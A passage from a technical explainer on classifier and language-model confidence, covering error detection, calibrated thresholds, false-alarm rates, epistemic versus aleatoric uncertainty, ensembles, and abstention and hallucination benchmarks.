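The count of 382 conditions is more impressive than the size of the gains. Compared with confidence alone, CANARY ranks the right answer above the wrong one in only 8 more of every 10,000 pairs for ViT-B/16 and 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. The conditions are far from independent, since 375 of them are artificial corruptions of the same validation images. Because confidence gets most of the weight, between 0.70 and 0.95, CANARY can't easily do much worse than confidence alone.

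Other feature methods were less reliable. A nearest-neighbour distance in the full feature space, used alone on ViT-B/16, had an AUROC of 0.494, slightly worse than guessing. The closest competing method, which combines confidence with the overall size of a residual, did worse than confidence alone in 96 of the 385 conditions, measured by excess AURC.

The gains were largest where confidence ranked errors poorly. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. On clean images, confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 in one and 0.865 in the other. Under shift, CANARY raised AUROC by 0.0008 in the first and 0.0042 in the second. An operator can therefore use clean validation data to estimate whether the method is likely to be worthwhile.

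CANARY cannot flag an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. The white dog from an earlier section is probably such a case, with both confidence and typicality high.

### Choosing a threshold from a few labels

Even a good ranking needs a threshold, and a threshold that works on a small labelled sample may let through too many errors later. The goal of Gogulapati's study was to find a threshold at which, with 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of the accepted predictions are wrong.

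For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati counted the accepted predictions and the errors among them in a calibration sample, then calculated an upper limit on the true error rate. If there are no errors among m accepted predictions, the limit is

1 − δ^(1/m)

where δ is the permitted chance that the limit is too low. With a single threshold fixed in advance, δ is 0.05, and 59 accepted predictions without an error are enough for a limit of 5 percent. But the study compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Dividing 0.05 by 315 to allow for this raises the requirement to 171 predictions without an error.

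With a calibration sample of 250 images, neither the distance nor the three-signal combination could meet the target at any threshold. With 1,000 images, entropy accepted 84.8 percent of the test images, of which 2.1 percent were misclassified. The three-signal combination accepted 80.6 percent, of which 2.2 percent were misclassified. Both error rates are well below 5 percent because the upper limits are conservative. The guarantee covers only new images from the same population as the calibration sample, so a distribution shift can void it.

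### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.99, and 1 percent of them are wrong. A detector flags 90 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the right answers:

- errors flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- right answers flagged: 0.1 × 9,900 = 990

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged predictions, or about 8 percent, are errors, so a reviewer has to check 12 on average to find one. For half the flagged predictions to be errors, the detector would have to flag only 0.9 percent of the correct predictions instead of 10 percent.

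| Share of predictions that are wrong | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The detector is the same in all three rows, and with just this one threshold, its AUROC is 0.90 in each. The AUROC does not reflect the difference between the rows because it compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time and ignores how many there are of each.

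For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are errors and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. On MNIST, with an error rate of 1.7 percent, the AUROC was 0.97 but this area was only 0.48. On CIFAR-100, with an error rate of 20.7 percent, the AUROC was lower (0.87) but the area was higher (0.62). Random flags would give an area about equal to the error rate, so both areas were well above chance.

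The detector can be useful despite its low precision. If reviewers catch all the flagged errors, only 10 remain among the other 8,920 predictions, and the error rate of the accepted answers falls from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent. This is worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than the effort of about 12 reviews. The flag should only trigger a check, because the flagged answer is right 92 percent of the time.

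Such a detector cannot rely on confidence, because all 10,000 predictions have the same confidence. Confidence also cannot identify classifier B's last 8 errors, which share a confidence of 0.99 with 792 correct answers. Classifier B's confidence has an AUROC of 0.90 over all predictions because it separates those at 0.99 from those at 0.54, but its AUROC among the predictions at 0.99 is 0.5. An AUROC over all predictions can therefore make a score look much better at finding high-confidence errors than it is. Kalita and Singh tested another score, the share of image changes that left the classifier's answer the same, and found it close to chance at identifying errors among high-confidence predictions.

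A detector that works among equally confident predictions also shows that the confidence score lacks some information about which predictions are wrong. In the example, at a confidence of 0.99, about 11 of the 1,080 flagged predictions should be errors, but 90 are, which gives a standardized discovery ratio (SDR) of 8.3. The classifier is calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on the flagged group. An operator could correct the scores by lowering the confidence to about 0.92 for flagged predictions and raising it to about 0.999 for the rest. Unlike recalibration based on confidence alone, this would improve the ranking of predictions, because it adds information the original score lacked.

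## What confidence reveals about what a model knows

A model's confidence may be 0.5 because the input doesn't settle the answer or because the training data contained too few similar inputs. More training data can help only in the second case, so it matters whether the score distinguishes the two.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty is aleatoric if the input does not determine the answer, as with the images on which annotators split. It is epistemic if it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both with a network trained on handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 should leave the network uncertain because the two classes overlap there. A picture of clothing should also leave it uncertain, this time because no training example showed how to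 treat such an input.

Three cases test how well the confidence of a two-class classifier reflects this difference.

| Case | Confidence | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Next flip of a fair coin, after 10,000 recorded flips | 0.5 | low |
| An unfamiliar input | 0.5 | high |
| An input far from all the training data | 0.99 | high |

The first two cases have the same score but different states of knowledge, like the two people with the coin in the section on surprise. A formula used by Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, shows what the score leaves out. Suppose that, before any flips, every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N flips with s heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is

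m = (s + 1) / (N + 2)

and the standard deviation of the belief about the coin's true chance of heads is

√[m(1 − m) / (N + 3)]

With no flips, m is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29. With 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips, m is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.005. If the next flip lands heads, m rises to 0.67 for the coin with no earlier flips and hardly changes for the coin with 10,000.

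The third case resembles a rule that uses only the observed share of heads. After a single flip that lands heads, this rule gives the next head a probability of 1, while the more cautious rule gives 0.67. Under the definition in the first section, caution need not conflict with perfect calibration. If coins come evenly from all possible biases, those that landed heads once will land heads again two-thirds of the time, so the cautious rule is calibrated and the confident one is overconfident. Grefsrud and colleagues conclude that caution and perfect calibration do conflict, because the observed share is correct on average for any given coin, whereas the cautious estimate is not.

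### Why confidence rises far from the data

ReLU networks are a common design in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In such a network, a confidence of 0.99 on an input far from the training data is expected. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that as an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, which moves it along a ray from the origin, confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction.

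1. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that produce one pattern form a convex region, and there are finitely many regions.
2. A straight ray that leaves a convex region can't return to it. The ray therefore changes region only finitely often, and beyond some value of α it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α × s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change.
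4. If one class has the largest slope, the gap between its logit and every other logit grows in proportion to α. The confidence is 1 / (1 + sum of e^(−gap)), so it tends to 1.

With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20. The confidence rises only because the distance grows, without any improvement in the evidence.

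The exceptions are ties for the largest slope, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by T only means that the input must be farther from the data to get the same confidence. The result depends on the architecture. The proof does not cover transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored examples, give each of K classes a probability close to 1/K far from the data.

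Real images cannot be scaled up indefinitely because pixel brightness has a maximum, so Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains within that limit. They searched for the smallest factor by which they could multiply images of random noise to raise a network's confidence to 99.9 percent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. After they brought the scaled pixel values back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95 percent for at least 98.7 percent of the images.

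Training can reduce overconfidence on the kinds of input it includes. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, including nearby variants found by searching for the highest confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this cut average confidence from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on photographs of house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. Average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training images but show other classes.

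### The argument against softmax confidence

Many researchers go further and hold that softmax confidence cannot express epistemic uncertainty at all. Their argument has four premises.

1. Epistemic uncertainty about an input depends on how much the models that fit the training data differ in their predictions for it.
2. A trained network is only one of those models, and its softmax output contains no record of what the others would predict.
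3. Training rewards intermediate probabilities where similar examples have different labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty.
4. Where there are no examples, the training loss does not constrain the confidence, and in a ReLU network the confidence usually rises with distance.

*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of the criticism that confidence reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. In its example, a network classified one CIFAR-100 image correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and another wrongly with a confidence of 0.998, although it ranked the second image's true class only 27th.

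They propose using information that softmax discards. Adding 10 to each of the animal logits 4, 2 and 1 leaves the confidence in "cat" at 0.844, but it raises the overall level of the logits, defined as

level = ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

from 4.17 to 14.17. For the two CIFAR-100 images, the levels were 32.49 and 14.08. Akhavan Attar and colleagues used the level to adjust prediction sets, which are lists of classes built to contain the true class a chosen share of the time. At 95 percent, one method's average list for CIFAR-100 shrank from 7.5 classes to 5.9.

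The level therefore carries useful information about difficulty. Akhavan Attar and colleagues claim that it measures epistemic uncertainty, but this is doubtful. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits does not change the log loss, so training does not directly tie the level to familiarity. The level also grows without limit along Hein and colleagues' ray whenever the top logit does, which would make a very distant input look extremely familiar.

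The first two premises establish that the cause of a confidence score cannot be determined from the score alone, as the coin and the unfamiliar input showed. The full conclusion needs further support, because the fourth premise does not establish how confidence behaves on the unfamiliar inputs a network encounters in practice. Confidence might fall on those inputs even though the loss does not require it.

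### How confidence still captures part of it

Pearce and colleagues argue that a classifier's confidence often falls on unfamiliar images. If confidence had no relation to epistemic uncertainty, ranking images by it would separate familiar from unfamiliar ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Published AUROCs range from 0.75 to 0.99, and methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

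They explain this by two tendencies of trained networks. The last layer assigns each class a direction in the space of features, and training spreads these directions out evenly. The earlier layers filter the input for whatever distinguishes the training classes. An unfamiliar image contains little of this, or contains it in unusual combinations, so its features are weak and point between the class directions. With simplifying assumptions, the confidence is then

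1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp[−r × (f + 1/(K − 1))])

where r is the strength of the features and f, between −1 and 1, is how closely they match the direction of the nearest class. With ten classes, a strength of 10 and a match of 0.9 give a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the strength and lowering the match to 0.5 reduces it to 0.70.

This formula is compatible with Hein and colleagues' proof, because multiplying an input by a large factor increases r without weakening the match, which raises confidence. But an unfamiliar photograph hasn't been multiplied in this way, and it usually has a lower r. In a direct test of the filter, Pearce and colleagues fed a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

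The filter also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same final features, because no score computed from those features can separate them. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Ranking images by the entropy of the softmax output gave an average AUROC of 0.884. Ranking them by an estimate of how common their final features were in the training data raised this to 0.926. They attribute the remaining 0.074 below a perfect score to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which assumes that their estimate was accurate. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had almost no overlap and an average AUROC of 0.995, though the unfamiliar images in that test came from very different subjects, such as satellite photographs and bean leaves.

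All these collections contain few ambiguous images, so a low confidence score usually means that the image is unfamiliar. If many training images were ambiguous, the network would correctly give them low confidence too, and unfamiliar images would be harder to pick out. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their results do not show whether confidence is well calibrated.

### Splitting uncertainty with an ensemble

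Researchers measure epistemic uncertainty more directly by replacing the single prediction with a distribution over predictions, called a second-order distribution. An ensemble approximates this distribution by training several networks from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Bayesian methods estimate how plausible each setting of the weights is. Dropout randomly switches off some of a single network's units to get varied predictions from it.

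The uncertainty of the combined prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

In an ensemble, the average entropy of the networks' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks estimates epistemic uncertainty. For example, given an unfamiliar input, five of ten networks might assign the first class a probability of 0.99 while the other five assign it 0.01.

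| Case | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, every network gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar input, networks split | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Distant input, every network gives 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Values are in nats and rounded. The split distinguishes the first two cases, which a single score could not do. Disagreement measures how much we expect to learn from the true label about which network is right, so it is closely related to Bayesian surprise. If every network gives a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, we learn nothing from the next flip about which network is right.

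The split still misses the third case unless the networks in the ensemble become confident in different classes, because each network tends to be highly confident far from the data.

### When every member is wrong in the same way

Networks trained on the same data can share a bias as well as knowledge. Ten networks that all learned to tell cats from dogs by colour may classify a white dog as a cat with 0.99 confidence. Their disagreement is zero because the training data contained no evidence against the rule they share.

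The error of the members also splits into two parts. If q is a member's probability for a class and p is the true probability,

average of (q − p)² = (average q − p)² + variance of q

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the spread. For the white dog, p for "dog" is 1 and every q is 0.01, so the error is 0.98 and is all bias. We can observe the spread but not the bias, because the bias depends on the unknown p. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) reports that Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman use a general version of this split to argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete.

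Grefsrud and colleagues observed the far-from-data problem in a setting where they knew every true probability. They generated points on a plane from two classes that differed in their typical distance from the centre, then compared six methods trained on 250 to 10,000 points. Four used deep learning: an ensemble, an ensemble with a loss designed to preserve disagreement, dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a second-order distribution directly. The other two, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, were Bayesian and used no neural network.

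All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where most of the data lay. Far from the data, the spread was close to zero for both ensembles and for dropout. Evidential deep learning had some spread at moderate distances on one dataset, but its uncertainty on ordinary test points grew with more training data, when epistemic uncertainty should shrink. The two Bayesian methods were more uncertain far from the data, but in an extra experiment where both classes had the same distribution, only the mixture was more uncertain there.

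On one of the two main datasets, the confident networks were nearly right in the outer area, where data were sparse, because the class they extended outwards was more common there. The cautious Bayesian methods had worse calibration scores in that area. A prediction can therefore be accurate without data to support it, and uncertainty justified by a lack of data can look like underconfidence.

These results come from points with only two coordinates, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising them. Pearce and colleagues argue that with two coordinates, a network has little to filter out, and the easiest way to make an unusual input is to move it outwards along a ray. Photographs are therefore likely to be a milder test. The experiment still shows that good calibration on familiar data is not evidence that a model's uncertainty will be useful on other data.

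### Testing the spread against labels

Hoarau proposes a way to check second-order predictions, which are distributions over class probabilities. A two-class model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the positive class occurs at a rate equal to the mean of that distribution.

Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose an ensemble of two networks predicts rain on two equally large groups of days. On the first group, both networks give 0.7, and it rains on 80 percent of the days. On the second, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.5, and it rains on 60 percent. The average prediction is always 0.7, and it rains on 70 percent of all the days, so the average is calibrated. The ensemble isn't epistemically calibrated, because 0.7 is wrong for each group.

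The spread of an epistemically calibrated model therefore adds no information about the label beyond the mean. In the example, a forecaster who saw the networks disagree could infer that rain is less likely than 0.7, but only because the model is miscalibrated. Likewise, if disagreement identifies errors among predictions with equal confidence, the ensemble has failed Hoarau's test.

Hoarau also states the criterion in terms of spread: the members' average squared distance from the true frequency must equal their variance. By the split above, that distance is the squared bias plus the variance, so the criterion holds exactly when the bias is zero. The test therefore checks only the mean for each pattern of predictions and can't detect a spread that is too wide or too narrow. If two networks always give a fair coin a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of heads, their mean is right and they pass with a variance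 of 0.16, just as two networks that both give 0.5 pass with a variance of zero. Only the second pair's variance reflects how well the data determine the coin's chance of heads.

In Hoarau's experiments, the best method depended on the data. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated on two overlapping clusters, which suited its straight-line boundary. On CIFAR-10, converted into ten yes-or-no tasks, it was second worst among the methods designed to produce such distributions, ahead of only random forests. Dropout and a related method did well. Epistemic calibration is difficult to measure because the measurement groups inputs by the predictions of all ensemble members at once, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of members.

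### Three kinds of confidence in language models

A language model that chooses among answers gives three signals of its confidence. Token probability is the probability it assigns to the text of an answer. Stated confidence is what it writes about its answer, such as "I am 90 percent sure". The third signal is whether it answers or abstains. A model can give an answer a token probability of 0.6, describe it as certain, and decline to answer a similar question, so measuring one signal is not enough to know the others.

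Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, studied the first signal with 7,731 facts. For each fact, they inserted every possible answer into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They computed the probability of each whole sentence and applied softmax across the answers, which turns the task into ordinary classification. They repeated this with five wordings. The table gives results for four of the 29 models. The calibration error is based on bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

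| Model | Accuracy | Brier score, one wording | Calibration error, one wording | Calibration error, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51% | 0.155 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24% | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.092 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.144 |

With one wording, nearly all the models were overconfident, but their confidence varies widely in how much it reveals about particular facts. Giving every Llama answer a 62 percent chance of being correct would produce a Brier score of about 0.235. Lower scores are better, so Llama's 0.130 is a large improvement. For RoBERTa-large, an older model trained to fill in blanks, a constant forecast would score about 0.17, less than half the model's 0.367. The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, so these figures may not describe the strongest current systems.

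Combining five wordings of a prompt works somewhat like an ensemble, except that the prompts vary instead of the networks. The combined confidence is the sum of the model's confidence on each wording that produced the chosen answer, divided by five. If three wordings produce that answer at 0.9 each, the combined confidence is 0.54. The score is therefore lower when the model's answer changes with the wording.

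Part of the improvement may have come about because Kissling and colleagues chose the answer with the lowest confidence as the combined answer. If four wordings gave "Afghanistan" at 0.9 and one gave "Iran" at 0.4, the combined answer would be "Iran", with a confidence of 0.08. Giving a low score to an answer that is probably wrong improves calibration, but it doesn't make the model's best answer more reliable.

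Confidence also depended on the number of answers offered. Small models became better calibrated as wrong options were added, while the calibration error of larger models levelled off after 15 to 20 options. Softmax makes the probabilities of the listed answers sum to 1 even if the true answer is missing. A high score therefore means that an answer is much more probable than the other listed options, which doesn't establish that the model knows the fact.

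Words expressing certainty or doubt had inconsistent effects. Adding "possibly" usually reduced overconfidence, as one would expect, but adding "certainly" also reduced it in two instruction-tuned Gemma models. Phrases such as "I'm 0% confident that" had smaller and more variable effects. Kissling and colleagues inserted these words themselves, so the experiment tests how a model's probabilities respond to such language, not whether the confidence it states on its own is accurate.

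### Confidence over a long task

Stated confidence has been a weak guide when language models work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers and reports experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

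Lin and colleagues show that an agent's confidence can be calibrated at each step but not for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, and the task succeeds only if every step is right.

| How the errors occur | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same task | 50% |
| Independently | 60% |
| All in the same tasks | 95% |

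Multiplying the ten scores gives 0.60, which is correct only in the second row. Each step of an agent builds on its earlier output, so the steps are unlikely to be independent. Some of the uncertainty also comes from tools and environments outside the model, and the model's probabilities may not reflect it.

### Guessing when a fact is unknown

Abstention is the easiest of the three signals to observe, because an evaluator only has to count refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both factual recall and the recognition of gaps in knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the proportion of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those on which it abstains.

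In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. It lists 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. These rates measure willingness to answer, not the probability that an answer is right. Because they leave out the questions a model answers correctly, the 59 percent figure does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 59 percent of the time.

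The same probabilities can produce very different rates. Suppose a calibrated model has 0.95 confidence on 600 questions and 0.3 on another 400.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 690 | 310 | 0 | 100% |
| Abstain below 0.5 | 570 | 30 | 400 | 7% |

The model's knowledge is the same in both rows, and only the threshold for answering differs. The best threshold depends on the scoring. If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing can only raise the score, and Artificial Analysis (2025) criticises other tests for rewarding it. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above 0.5. Under this scoring, the first policy gets 380 points and the second gets 540.

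A model can also have a low rate without broad knowledge, since a program that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In one list, LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. In an earlier list by Artificial Analysis, a model with about one billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

### Which inferences are sound

Confidence can be used most reliably to draw conclusions about groups of predictions. If a classifier is calibrated on a population, its confidence gives the expected error rate for new predictions from that population. This holds even if the classifier gives every prediction the same score, or is less accurate on some subgroups than its average confidence suggests.

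High confidence does not prove that a model knows the answer, even when the answer is right. The classifier that learned colour instead of species labels white cats correctly and with high confidence, but only because they are white, and the same rule mislabels white dogs. To rule out a rule like this, an evaluator needs inputs on which it and the intended rule predict different answers.

Low confidence shows that the model's output does not strongly favour one answer, but not why. Several independent labels for the same input can help find the cause. If informed annotators disagree, at least part of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If they agree and the classifier still gives a confidence of 0.5, the input determines the answer and the classifier has failed to learn it. More examples of that kind may then help, unless the model is too simple to learn from them.

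Disagreement within an ensemble supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2 for the same input, at least one of them is wrong about the true probability, though their average may still be right. If both give 0.9, they may both be right, or they may share a mistake that only a label from outside their training data would expose.
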